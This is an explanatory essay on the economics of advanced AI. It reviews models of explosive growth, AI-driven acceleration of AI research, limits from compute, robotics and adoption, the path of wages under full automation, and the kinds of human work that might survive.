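Jones and Tonetti run two main simulations. In the first, AI continues the patterns of the past, and growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the best reading is that growth speeds up until something outside the model, such as land or energy, stops it.

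Whether growth eventually explodes depends on

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g.

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, h is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and g is the growth of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With past patterns, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3 ≈ 0.98. Replacing 1.7 with the computer industry's rate of about 4% raises Φ to about 2.1.

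So even the slow simulation is close to the threshold. Its growth rate eventually approaches 19% a year, but so slowly that people alive today would hardly notice.

These numbers are preliminary, as Jones and Tonetti warn on the first page of their March 2026 version. In their January version, incomes in 2060 were 19% above the steady path instead of 13%. In the slides for a talk Jones gave in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the figure is 15%, and growth in 2040 in the fast simulation is 13%, up from nearly 10%. The size of the gains could easily change again, but the contrast between the two simulations has remained through these revisions.

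### Do they assume slow automation?

Some critics think growth in both simulations is too slow. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. In this view, it hardly matters how much the tasks that are human weak links slow the economy, because AI and robots will soon do them too. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they could hardly show the effect of recent AI.

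*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticizes the model for having a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks at once. In reality, automating a task that holds back the whole economy would be very profitable, so companies would aim their research at it. Coey also objects that the model has no way for AI to improve AI in particular, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

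I think the critics are right that much of the result depends on the speed Jones and Tonetti put into the model. Automation speeds up within the model, but they use historical data to set how fast machines improve. At 1.7% a year, halving the number of tasks that people still do takes about 41 years. If AI and robots could halve that number in ten years, x would be about 6.9% and Φ about 3.5, well above its value in the fast simulation.

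History gives a reason to doubt that x will rise so far. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines and the internet. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate for US business has also been fairly stable since 1950, despite the spread of computers. Jones explains this with the example of matrices, the grids of numbers used in much of science and engineering. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

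AI may differ from earlier computers because it can start making such decisions. The estimated automation rate in the software industry has already risen substantially. If rates in other industries also began to rise, that would be stronger evidence for the critics than any benchmark score.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Software is also used to automate other work. A program that controls a robot counts towards software's 2% of output, but it could replace labour in the other 98%. And if AI can do AI research, progress on automating all the remaining tasks could speed up. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bold version of this argument, in which millions of automated researchers overcome every remaining obstacle, including robotics.

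In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) test the idea with a model that has two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others, as when better software helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research leads to infinite growth within six years, even if machines take over only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the model, weak links do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

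The six years start only once AI does all software research, which it doesn't yet do. OpenAI's agents, for example, failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October. The simulation's result also depends on automation spreading quickly, which is the point that Jones and Tonetti's critics dispute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is now. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more researchers or more compute. In their model, this happens if

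(return to research) × (extra research per point of capability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on improving it have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the last term is about 6.5. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

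The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If none of that gain existed at the start, each point was worth

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range for added value in METR's survey, each point was worth only about 4%.

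The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of progress in algorithms range up to a tenfold gain each year, which would lower the threshold in the same formula from 15% to about 7%. A fourfold gain in productivity would pass that. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the value of each point to rise as AI becomes more useful to researchers. They cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

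METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic was also adding compute, so the acceleration may not have been self-sustaining.

### Compute, experiments and data

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the final training of its models used 10%. If a company had ten times as many automated researchers but no more chips, most of them would have to wait for compute or work on ideas that need very little of it. No one knows how far clever researchers could get by with fewer experiments. One study has tried to measure this, but its results were inconclusive.

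The world's total AI computing capacity, however, has been more than tripling each year, and AI companies can turn better models into revenue and spend it on chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration alone: 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and other chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. The last loop has the highest odds but also depends most on physical work, including building factories and power stations.

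Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), another model of AI and growth, includes some of these physical limits. In *GATE*, expanding quickly costs extra, so a country can't immediately turn a year's income into data centres. Users can also add a fixed resource such as land, which limits growth even when AI does nearly everything else.

Political opposition can also slow construction. Local resistance stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

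Data may be another limit. An AI can practise programming by running its code and seeing whether it works, but automatically checking whether someone has handled a business negotiation well is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI progress could accelerate rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, while remaining slow elsewhere. The same can happen within AI research. If training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, eliminating the computing needed for one only halves the total. The other process is again a weak link that limits the overall gain, and it could turn an apparent explosion in AI progress into a short spurt.

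Even very fast AI research might not speed up other fields equally. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the effect depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. A software experiment may take minutes, while researchers testing whether a drug prevents cancer may have to wait years to see who falls ill.

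### Robots and physical work

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

This prediction depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can now learn much as people do and mainly needs more compute and data, so the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. The post cites two robot-learning projects, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, as evidence that dexterity is solvable. Both use software to get skilled movement from imperfect hardware.

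Such projects show that robots can learn delicate tasks. They are much weaker evidence that an electrician could send a robot alone into an old house, where every wall is different and a mistake could start a fire. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Jones points out that more than twenty years have passed since the 2005 race for driverless cars organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and people still do most of the driving. But today's robots can benefit from AI that learns many tasks at once, which was not available to the cars of 2005.

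Even a perfect design would take time to produce in large numbers. Suppose a country has 50 million physical jobs and one robot can do each. Factories make 100,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they have made

100,000 × (2^n − 1)

robots, which passes 50 million in the ninth year. All these figures are invented, and the calculation ignores robots that wear out. But it suggests that manufacturing alone might delay the automation of physical work by years rather than decades, provided that factories can keep doubling their output.

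AI could transform the rest of the economy more easily if robots built the factories and the robots. In a review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to produce more machines without human labour would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. If they are right, AI that writes perfect code but can't help build a factory would probably transform the economy much less than AI that can do both.

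Anthropic's data show little use of Claude in many physical jobs, but they would miss a robot in a warehouse.

### Slow adoption

Businesses can also be slow to adopt technology that already works. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply that employment would be about 0.6% lower than without AI.

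Executives may underestimate the change. Most of those three years came before coding agents were common, and large firms adopted Copilot quickly. Executives' expectations also depend on how fast they assume AI will progress, and that assumption could be too high or too low.

Slow adoption holds back AI research less than it holds back the rest of the economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for a hospital to approve it or a builder to buy a robot. The company needs such customers mainly for money, which investors can supply for a while. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal before most other work changes. But if customers stay away for long enough, AI companies will find it harder to pay for more chips.

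## What would people earn if machines could do every job?

Even if machines could do every job, employers might still hire people, because chips and energy would be limited and often more valuable in other uses. But no employer would pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Economists disagree about how high that cost would be and whether most people would earn more or less than they do now.

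### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens if, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person, and the total amount of compute keeps growing. Compute here includes the energy and machinery for physical work. If patients prefer a human therapist, Restrepo models that as more compute needed to replace one. Restrepo discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

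If it takes α units of compute to replace one worker at a task, then L people and Q units of compute together do as much of it as

L + Q/α

workers.

Work is essential to growth if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing food and energy is essential, but crafts and hospitality are not. Restrepo shows that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of essential work. Suppose they did everything except repair power lines. As compute grew, the fixed number of repairers would hold back the whole economy, until compute was worth more in repairs than anywhere else. Machines would then start repairing lines too, though people could carry on alongside them. Non-essential work might still be done entirely by people.

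From then on, compute and human work simply add up. If all work is essential and all workers are alike,

output = A × (Q + cH),

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the number of workers, c is the compute it takes to replace one of them, and A is the output of one unit of compute. An extra worker adds as much as c extra units of compute, so the wage is A × c.

In the full model, workers have different skills, and each does the task where replacing them would take the most compute. People in jobs that stay entirely human earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise employers would switch to machines.

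Suppose there are 100 million workers, each can do the work of one unit of compute, and a unit of compute produces $50,000 of output a year.

| Units of compute | Output | Total pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $10 trillion | $5 trillion | 50% |
| 1 billion | $55 trillion | $5 trillion | 9% |
| 10 billion | $505 trillion | $5 trillion | 1% |

The wage is $50,000 in every row rather than falling to zero, because each worker still frees a unit of compute that can produce $50,000 of output elsewhere. It doesn't rise, because extra compute no longer makes workers more productive. The labour share tends to zero only because all other income grows.

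The economy could move quickly from the first row to the last. If AI computing capacity kept tripling every year, a hundredfold increase would take about four years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier agents at once, although those agents can't yet do every job.

Wages do rise in a version of the model where AI also does scientific research, because new knowledge makes people and compute more productive. The amount of compute also grows, however, so labour's share of income still tends to zero.

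### Higher wages than when?

Restrepo also finds that average wages after full automation are at least as high as before AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn the old wage there. In a competitive economy that already produces as much as it can, moving them couldn't raise total output, so they must have been earning at least that much before they left.

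The starting point in this proof is an economy with no compute, but today's workers have had computers for decades. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefits to workers "much less assured" if the starting point is today's partly automated economy.

A small example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose every meal needs cooking and delivering, and each of 100 workers can either cook or deliver one meal a day. Without machines, 50 people cook, 50 deliver, and average pay is half a meal a day.

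Machines then learn to cook, and they are so plentiful that cooking costs almost nothing. All 100 people now deliver meals, and pay doubles to one meal each. Finally, machines learn to deliver too. If one unit of compute replaces a worker at either task, a meal takes two units, so a worker again earns half a meal. Pay is no lower than it was without machines, consistent with Restrepo's proof, but it is half of what it was just before machines learned to deliver.

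Pay can end up higher if one of the tasks is hard for machines. Suppose it takes three units of compute to replace a driver and one to replace a cook, so producing a meal entirely with machines takes four units. Everyone then works as a driver, and each person earns three-quarters of a meal because their work saves three of those four units.

The average can also hide large losses. Suppose there are 50 cooks and 50 drivers who can't switch jobs, and it takes one unit of compute to replace a cook but only 0.1 to replace a driver. Cooking and delivering a meal then takes 1.1 units, so a cook earns 0.91 meals and a driver 0.09. Together the 100 workers earn 50 meals, as they did without machines, but the drivers have lost most of their pay.

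Cheaper machines therefore don't lower everyone's pay in this model. If it became ten times cheaper to replace both cooks and drivers, meals would also become ten times cheaper, and people could buy as many as before. Workers lose only when the cost of automating their jobs falls faster than the cost of automating other work.

Software developers could be among them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI estimates a thirteenfold annual fall across mathematics, science and games of skill. If an AI that could do a developer's whole job cost $1 million a year, and the price fell tenfold annually, after two years no employer would have reason to pay a developer more than $10,000 a year for that job. Neither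 set of tests covers physical work, where costs may fall more slowly.

### Comparative advantage and horses

Some economists find reassurance in comparative advantage, which holds that people can gain from trading even with someone who is better at everything. Noah Smith applies it to AI on his economics blog, Noahpinion, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, the same compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, but using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of care, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor.

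This argument can still hold if AI gets cheaper. As long as compute is limited, using it for one thing means giving up another, and a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. Workers in Restrepo's model keep their jobs for the same reason.

Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but wages could still be too low to buy enough food, as Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Suppose a person's best work is worth $20 a day, and food, rent and heating cost $15. Demand from data centres then raises the price of land and energy until the same necessities cost $40. The person still has a comparative advantage in something, and earning $20 is better than earning nothing, but they can no longer afford the necessities.

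Smith accepts this in Noahpinion. His argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Compute is such a limit, but people and data centres both need energy and land, so he favours restricting data centres' use of both. He also doubts that energy will be the main constraint on AI, because chip factories are so expensive and difficult to build. If chips are the main constraint instead, more of the scarcity would affect only AI, and human workers would be safer.

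Horses are the usual warning against relying on comparative advantage to preserve jobs. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they needed stables on valuable city land and people to look after them, and both the land and the people's time became more profitable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer than before. No law of economics ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want one.

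The horse analogy is a fair warning about wages but a poor guide to what would happen to people. A horse owned nothing, and its owner could get rid of it once its work was worth less than its keep. People can own homes and company shares, and they can vote for taxes and benefits. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. They write for Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work. But someone with no savings in a country without benefits would be in nearly the same position as the horse.

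### Korinek and Suh's wage collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a less comforting model. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do everything people can. In the model, machines gradually become able to do more complex tasks, and one unit of capital does as much as one worker at any task machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so every task is needed to some extent.

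Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the amount of capital per worker. As long as K is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), the wage is

w = A(1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)².

After that, people are no longer scarce. The tasks that only people can do no longer occupy every worker, so some have to do the same work as machines, and every worker earns A, the same as a unit of capital.

Korinek and Suh start with machines that can do 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker. These values give workers 66% of income, roughly as in a modern economy. The table sets today's wage at 100 and applies the formula.

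| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with today's capital | Wage with ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 36 |
| 30% | 67 | 72 |
| 61% | 100 | 209 |
| 80% | 44 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 468 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Automation first raises wages, because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. It then lowers them, because too many people compete for the tasks that remain. Abundant capital delays the fall and makes it steeper. With ten times the capital, people earn almost five times today's wage when machines can do 80% of tasks, because the remaining human work is so valuable. They lose nearly all of that once machines can do everything.

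Rising wages today would therefore not be evidence against a later collapse. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* estimates that further automation should still raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as it lowers labour's share of income. That would put all twelve countries on the rising side of the hump.

In reality, capital grows as people save and invest, so Korinek and Suh also simulate a race between automation and investment. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, investment keeps up and wages rise indefinitely. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates a large share of tasks, but some always need people. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth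 year, when there is enough capital to make human work scarce again.

A government could prevent the collapse by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, it would need to start in about the fourteenth year. Wages would then keep growing, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could have produced.

### Why the models disagree about wages

Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Korinek and Suh's, wages end up 64% below today's level, but that is also what people would earn with no automation at all. This is consistent with Restrepo's finding that workers end up no worse off than they would be without any compute.

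How far wages fall depends partly on how cheaply machines can replace people. Korinek and Suh assume that machines can replace people equally well at every task. Restrepo allows for work that takes a lot of compute to automate, like delivery in the meal example, and people who can do such work would earn more.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's estimate of the final wage misguided. There are many ways to turn a model of today's economy into one where machines can fully replace people, and they lead to very different wages. Trammell says Korinek confirmed that there was no particular justification for the one they chose. This weakens the 64% figure, but it doesn't show that wages would hold up.

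Investment also helps workers only if enough of it pays for things they can use. In one of Trammell's examples, firms can spend capital on machines that work alone or on tools for people. Suppose machines working alone return A per unit of capital, and L people with T units of tools produce √(T × L). Firms buy tools until these return the same as the machines:

½√(L/T) = A.

The wage is then

½√(T/L) = 1/(4A),

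so when the machines become twice as productive, wages halve. A builder might still be able to do the job, but a lender would rather finance a robot than a new van. The workers in Restrepo's AI-free zone would have the same problem if they needed to borrow money for tools. Wages could still rise in Trammell's example if technology improved human work as quickly as it improved the machines.

Restrepo finds that wages during the transition also depend on what limits the pace of automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, total wages rise smoothly on the way to full automation. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can cause sudden losses for some workers, while those whose work machines can't yet do may earn large premiums. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, sees similar premiums in today's building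 trades. Construction workers on US data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, presents a newer model that covers only the years to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 34% higher. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Workers get less of the gain if adding capital is slow and difficult, because the owners of existing capital then earn higher returns. Workers in non-cognitive jobs do so well partly because the model assumes no rapid progress in robots.

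Land is a more lasting problem, because investment can't produce much more of it. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource such as land or minerals 10% of income:

output ∝ (people + machines)^0.9 × land^0.1,

once people and machines can do the same work. If machines expand the combined workforce a thousandfold, the wage falls by half, since 1000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5. The rent on a piece of land rises about 500 times, since 1000^0.9 ≈ 500. A worker can still buy half as many goods in general, but can rent only a thousandth as much land. Since growing food takes land, food could become unaffordable long before wages approached zero.

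When land is scarce, machines that become cheaper at every task can hurt workers as a group, because the same investment buys more machines that compete with workers for land. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages in the gradual scenario then no longer keep rising but peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always need people.

Technological progress could offset this by getting more out of each hectare. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years but not forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Korinek and Suh find that automating research can restart wage growth after a collapse, but they expect scarce resources to eventually limit that growth.

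Restrepo acknowledges that his proof of higher wages fails if other resources are scarce. He argues that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, wages and land rents together would still rise, and people own land just as they own their labour. People as a group do own land, but a tenant who owns none would pay the higher rents without receiving any.

Thompson and colleagues raise the same objection about scarce materials such as rare earth minerals. They also question whether workers would still receive what their work is worth if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. They doubt that full automation would come quickly, because many tasks cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite a study of computer vision that estimated people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

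AI prices have recently fallen much faster than that. If a machine costs a thousand times as much as a person, halving its cost every year closes the gap in ten years, while cutting it by 90% every year closes the gap in three. But software benchmarks are a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can repair a roof. Roofers could remain scarce and well paid for years after AI has made developers' work cheap, unless so many former developers become roofers that roofers' pay falls.

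## What work might people still be paid to do?

Customers and employers might keep paying people for work that machines could do. Restrepo's model allows for crafts and hospitality in which people still do all the work. Optimists add that the economy keeps creating new kinds of jobs, that buyers often want a person to do the work, and that the law sometimes requires one.

### New kinds of work

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added since 1940 to the US Census Bureau's index, which lists about 30,000 titles. The estimate comes from comparing successive editions of the index. The additions include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970) and wind turbine technician (2010). The Bureau adds a title only once enough people report it, so sommelier was added only in 2010, though the job is much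 older.

The index doesn't show how many people hold each title, so if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, the method counted 5% of its workers as doing new work. The same economists later checked this method against what individual workers had written on survey forms. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.3% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, while the older method implies about a third. The 60% figure may therefore also be too high, although the error should be smaller over a longer period because new jobs have had more time to attract workers.

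The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain this history as a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and the creation of new tasks for them. Suppose the economy consists of 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them, earning 60% of income. Machines then take over 12, leaving people with 48. If 30 new tasks of the same value appear and people do them all, they have 78 tasks out of 130 and again earn 60% of income.

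Using patents, Autor and colleagues found that new job titles follow inventions that improve what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails. Inventions that do the workers' tasks for them, such as a 1976 machine for processing mail, reduce employment without creating new titles. Automation seems to have cut demand for workers more sharply since 1980 than before, while the boost to demand from the first kind of invention has not grown, but the measures are too crude to be sure of either trend.

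AI might do the new tasks too. The economist Daniel Susskind has described how machines could take over an ever larger set of tasks until labour's share of income approaches zero. The historical record can't rule this out, because earlier machines, such as mail sorters, couldn't learn new jobs as people can, and AI may be able to. Job titles also miss any new task that machines did from the start, because the census records only people's jobs.

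Even if people get the new tasks first, their advantage may not last. Autor and colleagues found that jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 pay about 5% more than comparable older work. The premium is under 2% for jobs from the previous two decades and has disappeared for jobs from the 1970s. They think the premium fades as more people acquire the skills. An AI that could learn a new job within months would make it fade much sooner.

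### Will buyers pay more for a person?

Some jobs have survived the invention of machines that can do them. Adam Ozimek's main example, in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, is the pianist. The player piano dates from 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire people to play. The United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. But one reader replied that the population has grown much faster, so there are about half as many musicians per head as in 1900. Ozimek also cites the 1.9 million waiters who still work in the US, although restaurants have had ordering tablets for over a decade. This is weaker evidence because the tablets replace only part of a waiter's job and can't bring food to the table.

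Experiments on how people value human and AI work give mixed results. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas describes one in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made by AI. Imas attributes the gap to buyers assuming that anything made by AI can be reproduced. According to MIT Sloan, the earlier paper *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* found that people rated content more highly when they knew a person had made it, but didn't mark AI content down.

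People may rate a story more highly when they think a person wrote it, yet not pay more for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who thought it was by AI rated it lower, but they offered as much money and effort to read the rest and spent as long reading. Stuff (2025) reports that almost 40% of participants nonetheless said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story.

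The least encouraging result for human workers comes from an experimental market for games. *Creative destruction* (2026) reports that players preferred the AI's games even when the experimenters made it very clear that no person had helped make them. Telling players that a human designer would receive the money they offered made no difference.

Music and pictures fall somewhere in between. Listeners enjoy AI music and may even prefer it, but their preferences change once they learn its origin, according to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses 542,208 guesses by 11,123 people about whether pictures were made by humans or AI. People's favourites tended to be pictures they believed were made by humans, but the two most popular were made by AI. If buyers can't tell which work is human, their preference for it doesn't help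 artists much. This is less of a problem for live performers and athletes, because the audience can see them doing the work.

The preference also has to be large enough to cover the difference in price. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $30 for a poster by a person and up to $20 for one by a machine. If the person's poster costs $25 and the machine's costs $1, the buyer gains $5 from the first and $19 from the second, so they choose the machine's poster despite valuing it less. The artist would have to charge less than $11 to win the sale. Most households made a similar choice when they bought factory furniture instead of handmade.

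These experiments can't show whether people would keep this preference after years of living with good AI. There are historical examples of both outcomes. People still spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better. But cinema audiences accepted recorded sound, and the musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs.

Posters and games also reveal little about nursing or teaching. In an interview with the podcaster Patel, Imas suggests that AI could do nearly all of a doctor's tasks while patients still paid for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. But Imas admits there are no data on which jobs are like this. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human at each step.

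### Do richer societies buy more human work?

Imas expects AI to shift spending towards a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. As machines make other things cheaper, people have more money left over for these. Farming employed about 40% of US workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, because when food got cheaper, people bought other things with the money they saved. Rich households already spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also points to Starbucks, which tried running its cafes with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and now hires more baristas per store. The company still plans to expand its use of AI wherever that improves service, according to Fortune (2026).

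Even a mild preference for human services could in theory direct most spending to people. Trammell shows this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services at most 1. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for services. The share of spending that goes to people is therefore

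Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K)).

If L stays at 1, this share is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. When K is 10, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the formula assumes that nobody invents new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Today, wages in the entire US arts, entertainment and recreation sector equal less than 0.6% of national output.

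Time also limits demand for live performance. Even a free concert takes up an evening, and fewer people may want to spend one that way as machine-made entertainment improves. Wealthy people who want status don't have to hire staff to get it, since they can compete by owning companies instead.

Imas replies that labour's share of income can fall while the relational sector remains a substantial part of the economy, and that care and education are much bigger than the arts. Imas also thinks today's billionaires, who buy plenty of handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, show what others will want when they are richer. Trammell answers that billionaires can only choose from goods that exist today. The budget of a very rich person in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an ordinary American spends the same income now. Trammell has the better argument about labour's share of income,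 because new goods have kept the share spent on performers tiny through centuries of growth. But a small share doesn't necessarily mean low pay, as Restrepo's model shows.

### A small share of a much larger economy

Suppose national output is 100 today and workers receive 60. Output then grows fivefold to 500, machines produce nearly everything, and people spend 10% of their income on human services. If all of that goes to the workers, they receive 50. Labour's share of output has dropped from 60% to 10%, but total pay has fallen by only a sixth. If half as many people work, each earns two-thirds more than before.

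The result depends heavily on the 10% share spent on human services. If people spent only 2%, the economy would have to grow thirtyfold to keep total pay at 60. At 0.6%, the share that now goes to wages in the arts and recreation, it would have to grow a hundredfold.

Fivefold growth takes about 81 years at 2% a year and 17 years at 10%, the rate that Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation approaches by 2040. If machines took over most jobs well before then, workers could spend years on much lower pay. Income from work might also be very unequally divided. Trammell notes that a few star entertainers could hold up the labour share while typical wages kept shrinking relative to the economy.

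### Jobs that the law reserves for people

A law can preserve a job whatever customers prefer. For example, it is illegal to practise medicine without a licence. Liability works less directly, because a hospital that might have to pay for a mistake may want a doctor to check the AI's work and answer for it.

The number of jobs such rules save depends on what they require. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day, and the law later allows AI to read them as long as a radiologist signs each report. If checking and signing a report takes a tenth as long as reading a scan, one radiologist can handle 500 scans a day, and nine out of ten radiologists' jobs disappear unless demand for scans grows. A rule that sets a staffing ratio protects jobs better. A nursery that must have one adult for every four children needs 25 adults for 100 children, however good its machines are.

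That protection costs money. If each of those adults earns $40,000, staff cost $10,000 per child. If machines could safely do half the work, the rule would cost parents or taxpayers about $5,000 per child each year, minus the cost of the machines. The expense might be worthwhile if children need human company or if staff catch dangerous mistakes. Otherwise the rule amounts to a subsidy for the staff, paid by families with young children.

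Licensing can also shut out people who have lost other jobs. Autor argued in 2024 that AI could help more workers do tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly trained experts. He presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. A former developer with some medical training and a good AI might be able to treat simple illnesses, but not if the law allows only doctors to do so.

Governments can also repeal these protections. In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol, which preserved a job that nearly vanished elsewhere. Oregon had a similar ban for more than 70 years but largely lifted it in 2023. Even where a rule remains, clients can get round it, for instance by asking a chatbot for legal advice.

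The case for keeping people in elected and judicial office is stronger, because it doesn't depend on their doing the work better than AI. Voters can remove a politician, and a judge can be held personally responsible for abusing power. But very few people hold these offices. The US Congress, for example, has 535 voting members.

### Could this work employ most adults?

Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar services, a little under a third of all US workers. These services would have to employ about three times as many people as they do now to absorb everyone in other jobs. The count also includes many people whose customers might accept a machine if a good one existed.

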